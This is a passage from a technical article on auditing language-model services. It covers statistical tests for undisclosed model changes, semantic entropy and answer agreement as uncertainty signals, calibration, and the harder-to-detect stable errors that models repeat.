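A large baseline also helps. If several hundred earlier runs had established that the model's normal rate of right answers was 70%, the chance of getting 9 or fewer in 20 new runs would be only 1.7%. The tester can build this baseline once and reuse it every week.

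For a whole set of questions, the tester can shuffle the dates among the runs of each question, recalculate the change in average accuracy and repeat this a few thousand times. The real change is notable if few of the shuffled changes are as large. Shuffling within each question prevents differences in difficulty between questions from adding variation unrelated to time.

Detecting a fault that affects a small share of requests takes a much larger sample. Suppose a bug reaches 16% of requests, as in the worst hour of August 2025, and lowers accuracy on those requests from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy then falls only to 83.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a tester needs about 440 independent answers from each period, and a bug that lasts an hour may end before the tester has collected them.

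Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a year of weekly tests has about a 93% chance of producing at least one, if the tests are independent. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The monitor multiplies the scores as new data arrive. If nothing has changed, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it.

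In the Olympic example, if the known baseline is 70% and the tester decided in advance to look for a fall to 45%, each wrong answer multiplies the product by 0.55/0.30, or 1.83, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. A week with 9 right and 11 wrong answers brings the product to about 15, which is not enough for an alarm. A second week like it would bring the product to more than 200.

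### Detecting a changed model without an answer key

Accuracy can stay the same when a company swaps the model, so several statistical tests compare the text of the answers instead. People can also use these tests to check whether a reseller is providing the model it advertises. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that such a test might need to catch, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits).

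*Model Equality Testing* (2024) needs only two collections of answers, one from a trusted source and one from the service under test. It measures whether answers from different collections differ more than answers within the same collection. In the simplest form, which only checks whether two answers match, the distance is

$$D = a_P + a_Q - 2a_{PQ}$$

where $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are the agreement rates within the collections and $a_{PQ}$ is the agreement rate between them. If one model says St. Louis 70% of the time and the other 45%, with Chicago making up the rest, the three rates are 0.58, 0.505 and 0.48, so $D$ is 0.125. Identical models would give 0, apart from chance. For longer texts, the paper counts the positions at which two answers have different characters, which detects differences with fewer samples than looking for exact matches.

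A provider could try to avoid detection by swapping the model on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't single them out. As *DiFR* (2025) summarises the method, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the reference copy assigns to its text. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally common. The auditor needs to run a copy of the model locally, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT-6. For those, a user can only compare today's answers with saved ones.

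Prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between next tokens are useful for detecting updates, because a small change in the model can reverse which token it favors. *Behavioral Fingerprints* describes an existing method, B3IT, that searches for such prompts on a particular service. The tester may have to find new prompts after each change, since the near-ties can shift to different prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints* instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every service, which makes long-term records easier to compare.

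*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used an even cheaper signal, the probabilities that a service reports for a single token. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a strict threshold that suits a study with roughly half a million checks. They concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread, including on services that run openly published models. When the researchers asked about suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

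These alarms do not show that any factual answer has changed. A new rounding method could trigger one while every city and date in the answers stays the same, and a model could change its answers on a few obscure facts without triggering any. The alarms are best used to decide when to repeat the graded questions. A lightweight check can run every hour, and an alarm can start the full test while the change is still recent.

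## Using agreement among answers as a sign of certainty

A model tends to give the same answer every time when it has learned a fact well, but its answer often changes from run to run when it is guessing. Disagreement among repeated answers can therefore be a sign of error even before anyone has checked the correct answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Checking whether answers agree does not reveal a wrong answer that the model repeats in every run.

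Researchers first collected repeated answers to improve accuracy. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Many systems now use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, although Wang and colleagues did not intend it as one, as Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In 2023 Manakul and colleagues used the same idea to detect errors. Their SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other samples from the same model and needs no outside source of facts. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy that year, and Farquhar and colleagues published a more developed version in *Nature* in 2024.

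### Computing semantic entropy

The tester sends one question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. A language model judges this using the question as well as the answers, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

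If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten runs of the Olympic question produce the answer St. Louis six times, Chicago three times and Paris once. The three groups contribute $-0.6\ln 0.6 = 0.31$, $-0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.36$ and $-0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.23$, which add up to an entropy of about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers are St. Louis, the entropy is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If all ten answers are different, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

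Farquhar and colleagues call this way of counting answers the discrete version. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. The two performed similarly, and the discrete version also works on services that hide these probabilities.

Without the grouping step, ten runs that all name St. Louis in differently worded sentences would also have an entropy of 2.30, so a model that gave the same answer every time would appear as uncertain as one that gave ten different answers.

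Differences in precision can still make the program overestimate uncertainty. In one of the *Nature* examples, it separated answers that gave 1998 as the launch of a digital television service from those that gave 1 October 1998, and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. Refusals can make it underestimate uncertainty, because ten replies of "I don't know" all agree and so have an entropy of zero. When more than half of GPT-4's answers contained words such as "unknown" or "not available", Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum instead.

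### The 2024 result and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. They took 400 test questions from each set and removed any passages that contained the answers. For every question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 graded against the answer key.

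Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer looked more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Three other methods did worse. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.691, a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, scored 0.698.

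All six of those models are now old. Ding's audit covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 265,000 answers to science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics problems (AIME). Ding measured agreement as the share of 50 runs that gave the most common answer. Agreement correlated positively with whether that answer was right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

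The correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. At least 80% of the runs agreed on 77% of its GPQA results, so there was little variation to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The data came from 53 members of a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, which adds noise. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one fixed prompt. Again, GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and no more accurate, but the difference in correlation was not statistically significant.

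Disagreement among answers may be even rarer in newer models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, asking each question five times. All five answers matched on 92% to 94% of the questions, so disagreement could flag 8% at most. Accuracy was around 97%, so there were also far fewer errors to flag.

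*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of actions each agent took on the same question. GPT-5 was right 86% of the time when it used no more than two sequences and 53% when its behaviour varied a lot, and the figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 87% and 41%. Among questions that most models found easy, the gaps shrank to 7 and 17 points, which suggests that hard questions cause both the variation and much of the error. This weakens the case that inconsistency itself causes mistakes, but variation can still be a useful warning because users rarely know beforehand which questions are hard.

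Very small models may not give a usable signal. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question. Agreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.638, and semantic entropy was higher for correct responses, the reverse of what is expected. The test had only 600 answers, so it is weak evidence against the method, but it is a good reason to check the direction of any score on questions with known answers before relying on it.

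### Choosing how to sample

Taking more samples makes it less likely that a guess will be mistaken for knowledge. If a model is equally likely to name either of two cities, five runs will all agree 6% of the time and ten runs 0.2%. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, say it is usually 5 to 10 times that of a single answer.

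Sampling can stop early when the answers clearly agree. Ding simulated such a rule on the stored answers and found that it needed 19.8 runs on average instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. Repeated answers also often begin with the same words ("The capital of Brazil is"), so Gao and colleagues' software reuses the computation already done on a shared opening. This made generation up to three times faster without lowering the AUROC, but it requires control of the software that runs the model, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

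The temperature has to be high enough for alternatives to appear. In the earlier example, where St. Louis had a probability of 0.6 and Chicago 0.4, ten runs at temperature 1 would all agree only 0.6% of the time. At temperature 0.2, they would all agree 29% of the time, even though the model's knowledge is no better. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1, excluded the least likely tokens, and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. Few testers check the effect of temperature thoroughly, because doing so requires many more answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, skipped a full comparison of temperatures, which would have required 685,000 more answers per setting.

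#### Sampling across paraphrases

Repeating a question in a single wording can miss uncertainty that another wording would reveal. The model described earlier answers "St. Louis" with probability 0.95 under one phrasing and 0.55 under another. Ten runs of the first phrasing will all agree about 60% of the time, but ten runs split evenly between the two phrasings will all agree only about 4% of the time.

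A tester can split entropy, like variance, into a part due to wording and a part due to chance. If Chicago is the only other answer, the pooled answers are 75% St. Louis and have an entropy of 0.56. The average entropy within each wording is 0.44, which is the part due to chance, and the remaining 0.12 is due to wording.

The main drawback is having to check the paraphrases, since one that changes the meaning will produce a false alarm. There is also less evidence that rephrasing helps than that plain repetition does. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing as a possible extension but did not test it. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can shuffle the options instead. When Ding did this with 48 GPQA questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same on 56% of them for GPT-4.1 and on 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. If a model picks option C fifty times, its choice may therefore partly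 reflect the option's position in the list.

#### Long answers

A biography may contain a dozen facts, and two versions can differ because one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the average entropy of the answers to its questions, with the original claim counted as one of the answers. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were likely to be true.

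This shows the reader which sentence to doubt, but it takes 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography with seven claims. The questions were also the main source of error, because some missed the point of the claim.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation. It samples the whole response 25 times, regardless of how many claims there are to check, and determines whether each sample supports, contradicts or does not address a given claim. The score is the entropy over those three outcomes. If the model invents a detail that none of the 25 samples mentions, all 25 count as "does not address" and the entropy is zero, the same as if they had all supported the claim. Anyone who uses this score should also check which outcomes the samples produced.

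#### Cheaper substitutes

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it writes a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains them to predict semantic entropy, so once trained, they need only one run per question. Training still requires many sampled answers, though no answer key, and the method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial services. Probes may also transfer poorly to new kinds of questions. The classifier in the *Nature* study, which learned from right and wrong answers, did worse on question sets it had not been trained on.

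The token probabilities in a single answer take even less computation to obtain, but whether a high probability signals a right answer can depend on the model's settings. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

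Developers can also train a model to check whether its own answers agree. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question, answer a related one such as a rephrasing, and then answer the original again, all within one response. The models were trained to abstain if their two answers to the original question conflicted. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best-scoring version reduced wrong answers from 14.8% of questions to 10.1%, but also reduced right answers from 79.9% to 75.0%.

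### Turning the score into a decision

To decide when to trust an answer, the tester needs a set of questions with known answers that resemble the ones users will ask. The tester runs each question ten times, sorts the questions by agreement or entropy and records how often the commonest answer was right. Suppose 200 questions give these results:

| Runs that agree | Questions | Right | Share answered so far | Accuracy so far |
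|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 92 | 50% | 92% |
| 8 or 9 | 40 | 30 | 70% | 87% |
| 6 or 7 | 30 | 16 | 85% | 81% |
| 5 or fewer | 30 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

A plot of the last two columns shows the tradeoff between accuracy and the share of questions answered at each threshold. A system that answers everything is right 73% of the time, and one that answers only when all ten runs agree is right 92% of the time but leaves half the questions unanswered. If the curve is flat, the score doesn't help the system choose which questions to answer, whatever its AUROC. Which of two scores works better can also depend on how many answers the system rejects. On the biographies, semantic entropy gave the best accuracy until the system had rejected about 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly better.

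Overall accuracy can stay high even when many of the answers added by a lower threshold are wrong. Lowering the threshold from ten matching runs to eight still gives an overall accuracy of 87%, but only 75% of the added answers are right. The tester should decide whether to include a group of answers by looking at the accuracy of that group alone.

How accurate it has to be depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $q$, answering has a positive expected score when

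$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 1$, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. With $p = 9$, it should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. For the group in the table with eight or nine matching runs, answering is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 3. Ordinary accuracy scoring is equivalent to $p = 0$, which makes any guess better than none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because they are graded this way.

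Besides answering or replying "I don't know", many systems can check an answer, for example by searching the web or passing the question to a person. Such a system could answer when all ten runs agree, check when six to nine agree, and otherwise reply "I don't know". Checking the middle group is worthwhile if preventing the errors is worth the time and money it takes.

#### What abstaining costs in practice

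Altinisik and colleagues measured what happens when models abstain because their sampled answers disagree. The first four columns of figures are percentages of TriviaQA questions. The last column, calculated from them, gives the penalty $p$ above which abstaining is worthwhile.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
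| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 | 32.1 | 21.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 58.4 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

For Gemma-2-9B, abstaining removed about half the wrong answers and very few right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it removed most of the wrong answers but also more than a quarter of the right ones. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the harm and good are equal.

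Ding's figures show a similar spread. On GPQA, accepting an answer only if at least 80% of runs agreed raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning from 58% to 72%, and the system still answered 59% of the questions. The same rule let GPT-4.1 answer 77% of the questions but raised its accuracy only from 48% to 52%. A threshold that works for one model therefore may not work as well for another.

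The tester should also confirm the chosen threshold on a second set of questions, because the cut-off that performs best on a small set does so partly by luck. Even without that problem, 92 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 85% to 96%, so the tester would need more questions to support a claim of 90% accuracy.

### Reading answer frequency as a probability

A model is calibrated by answer frequency if the share of runs that give its most common answer matches the probability that the answer is correct. For example, among all the questions on which its most common answer appears in 70% of runs, 70% of those answers are correct. A model that names the same city in 70% of its runs has a 70% chance of being right only if it is calibrated in this way.

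Wei and colleagues tested whether agreement among answers indicates certainty by asking each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouping identical answers. For all four OpenAI models, answers given more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of answers roughly equaled their accuracy. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently gave figures that were too high.

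Part of the mismatch between frequency and accuracy can come from the way testers calculate frequency. If a model is equally likely to name either of two cities, each city's true share is 50%. But in five runs, one city must appear at least three times, and the more frequent city's share averages 69%. In 50 runs it averages about 56%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this inflation by choosing the most common answer in one half of the runs and measuring its frequency in the other half. This method can underestimate the frequency, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the one the model is most likely to give.

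They applied the method to five commercial models, with 50 runs per question and a judge model to group the answers. To measure calibration, they sorted the questions into ten bands of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of questions. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On SimpleQA the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap for stated confidence | Gap for answer frequency |
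|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Answer frequency was closer to actual accuracy than stated confidence was for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose most common answer appeared in 84% of runs on average but was right only 48% of the time. Splitting the runs in half lowered the gap between frequency and accuracy by at most 0.02, so with 50 runs, the inflation explains very little of the overconfidence. Refusals can add to the overconfidence if the grouping treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer that the model repeats.

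The training that turns a language model into an assistant is a more likely cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Later training to follow instructions could destroy this calibration, as could step-by-step reasoning in mathematics. The good result for o1-preview suggests that reasoning harms calibration less, or not at all, when the task is to recall a fact.

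#### When the settings are hidden

Changing the temperature changes how often a model gives its most common answer, but it may not change the chance that this answer is right. In the Olympic example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the share of runs that produce the answer St. Louis from 60% to 100%, but St. Louis is no more likely to be correct. A model can therefore be well calibrated at one temperature and overconfident at another.

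Many reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), a study of how models judge rule violations, set out to adjust the temperature of four models until their answers varied as much as people's do. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, changing the temperature was either unsupported or not recommended, so the researchers varied the reasoning effort instead. This is not an equivalent substitute, because effort also changes how the model works out its answer. Ding also could not control the temperature in tests of three Claude models, which reasoned internally even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

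If two such services differ in calibration, a tester can't tell whether one model is better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, or just samples with more randomness. The tester can still measure how often answers given at a particular frequency are correct on one service. If answers that match in nine or ten runs out of ten are right 80% of the time, the tester can report 80% as their accuracy, and that figure remains valid until the provider changes the model or its settings.

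## How far stable and unstable answers can be trusted

An answer can be stable or unstable, and it can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. A model may name St. Louis every time (stable and right) or Chicago every time (stable and wrong). If it switches between the two, someone who asks once may get St. Louis (unstable, but right on this occasion) or Chicago (unstable and wrong). Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and repeated runs then show which answers are stable. The counts here are invented:

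| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 600 | 120 | 83% |
| Unstable | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |

An answer to a question asked only once has a 70% chance of being right. That chance rises to 83% if the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated, and falls to 36% if it doesn't. But 120 of the 300 errors (40%) are stable, so repeating the question doesn't flag them. Repetition shows whether an answer is stable, but finding out whether it is right takes information from outside the model.

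### Whether the two kinds of error do different harm

Ganesh and colleagues argue that benchmarks should count stable and unstable errors separately because they do different harm. One of their examples is an exam question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B picked different answers, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept picking tetracycline. Tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy, unlike the alternative, amoxicillin. An ordinary benchmark would count one error for each model.

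When a model's errors are unstable, people get conflicting answers, which can confuse even an expert and erode trust in the model. Unstable errors also allow cherry-picking. If a model gives a convenient wrong answer in 20% of runs, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once. A stable error spreads the same misinformation to everyone who asks. Measuring the model's uncertainty can catch unstable errors, but stable ones may require better training data or fact-checking against outside sources.

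Distinguishing stable from unstable errors helps in choosing a remedy, but the two cause some of the same harm. If a million people ask a question and 30% get a wrong answer, the model has misinformed 300,000 people, most of whom have no reason to ask again. Testers can find a stable error more easily because any single run reveals it, whereas a spot check will usually miss an error that appears in one run out of ten.

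Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were stable. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The medical questions in Med-HALT produced far more unstable errors.

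Some stable "errors" are debatable. When asked for people from America who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the same model named Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi. The benchmark counts this as wrong because Fermi was born in Italy, though he later became a US citizen. Instability can also point to a flawed question. On TruthfulQA, the model switched answers mostly when the question needed clarification or the correct answer was unusual, such as "I have no comment".

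### Unstable answers that happen to be right

Ganesh and colleagues say that an answer that depends on the question's wording deserves the same caution whether it is right or wrong. This is hard to dispute from the user's side, because someone without an answer key can't tell the 100 right unstable answers in the example from the 180 wrong ones. Each has a 36% chance of being right, and those that turn out to be right were no safer to rely on than the rest.

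Calling all such answers "randomness" is too broad. With the cut-off at an agreement rate of 0.8, the label includes the answers to a question that a model gets right in 88% of wordings. Someone who asks that question once will usually get the right answer. Even a 36% chance of being right is far better than guessing when a question has thousands of possible answers. Caution should therefore depend on how much the answers disagree, which a single cut-off hides.

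### What detection methods detect

Several methods try to flag false answers using only the model itself. Ganesh and colleagues tested four scores on 16 models:

- how improbable the chosen answer was to the model (perplexity);
- how evenly the model's preference was spread over the options (entropy);
- how much adding the answer changed the model's internal representation of the question;
- the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

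For each model, the researchers averaged each score separately for right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed across the 16 models by more than chance would explain. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. Four scores and three sets of questions gave 12 comparisons of each kind. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six of 12.

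Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is too broad, because six of their 12 comparisons found a significant difference in scores between right and wrong answers. All four scores failed on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, but three of the four succeeded on each of the other two sets. The researchers compared only averages, and they acknowledge that the scores may predict individual errors better than these comparisons indicate. None of the scores compared several sampled answers, as semantic entropy does.

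Their explanation is still sound. A method with no outside information can only measure how strongly a model favours an answer, so it finds errors only to the extent that the model favours wrong answers less than right ones.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder it is to detect a model's errors when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a science dataset.

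In tests of nine open Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the example above, suppose a better model cuts the unstable errors from 180 to 60 and still makes the 120 stable ones. Total errors fall from 300 to 180, but the share that an agreement check misses rises from 40% to 67%.

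To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired the same number of errors of each kind with the same number of right answers and calculated the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
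| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal numbers | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors partly by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because every sample agreed, so their entropy is at or near zero, about as low as any correct answer can score. The other three methods don't measure agreement, so their lower scores are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect. The classifier still did fairly well, which means that a model's internal numbers can contain signs of an error that its answers don't show. However, it had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, and it did worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

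These results also explain why a method's average score can mislead. If a share $w$ of a model's errors are self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both comparisons, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{vary}}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{vary}}$ are the scores for self-consistent and varying errors. For Llama-3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.46 and 0.88. It would therefore score 0.80 overall if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, but only 0.63 if three fifths were. A tester can't assume that a good published score will hold for a topic on which the model has more fixed misconceptions.

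### How later training can make errors steadier

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open, suggesting misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the effect of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from their counts:

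| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers right before | Confident answers right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Confident errors rose sharply after post-training in every model, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In a second comparison in the paper, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed it, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

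Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, through each stage of its training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after training with automatically checked rewards. They blame the training on pairs, which rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. The reward never quite stops growing as the gap widens. This training can widen the gap even when the model lacks the relevant fact, so its confidence can rise with no gain in knowledge.

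Answers that models gave with high confidence at temperature zero were usually stable too. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten more answers to each question. At temperature 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's persisted. At 1.0, 44.1% and 49.5% did. Raising the temperature seldom produced the right answer, which appeared in only about 7% of Mistral's samples at 0.7 and 12% at 1.0.

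The 68% and 72% apply only to confident errors. Persistent confident errors make up about 7% of Mistral-7B's roughly 13,000 wrong answers and about 9% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. Less confident errors can also repeat, so the full share of stable errors is probably higher.

According to Huang and colleagues, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training. This can't be true of post-trained models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues got an average of 0.79 with such models. The 0.51 may apply only to confident answers, for which a simpler measure of agreement scored 0.54 on Mistral and 0.52 on Qwen.

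Both studies tested detection only on small open models, and leading commercial models may have a different mix of errors. But at least one commercial model shows some sign of the same problem. In the calibration test by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its most common answers far more consistently than their accuracy justified.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not repeat the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

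They used this to improve their classifier. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another small classifier estimates from the second model's internal numbers whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' estimates. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model processes each answer only once, which takes far less computation than sampling ten new answers.

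Larger second models helped more. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the SciQ questions, its own classifier scored 0.83. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.84 or 0.85, and adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's internal numbers. So part of the benefit probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge, not just from using two models.

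Users of closed services can't read a model's internal numbers, but they can put the same question to another company's model and compare the answers. Suppose that in the example, the second model repeats 9.6% of the 120 stable errors and agrees with 90% of the 600 stable right answers. The models then share about 12 wrong answers and 540 right ones, so a shared answer is right 98% of the time. They also disagree on 60 questions that the first model answered correctly.

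That estimate is optimistic. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, one five times the size of the other, and two models that learned from much the same web pages may share more misconceptions. The figure also leaves out cases in which the second model gives the same wrong answer only some of the time. The other 90.4% includes questions that the second model got wrong in a different way, so disagreement between two models doesn't show that the second is right.

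### What people do when they see conflicting answers

Conflicting answers are only useful as a warning if people respond to them sensibly. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers, some naming the United Kingdom (correct) and some Germany (incorrect). People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. Their scores on questions about the text were similar to other people's, but were higher after adjusting for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. This advantage in scores appeared with two passages but not with three.

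Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their first answer for the one in most of the passages:

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three, all with the same answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, one of them disagreeing | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

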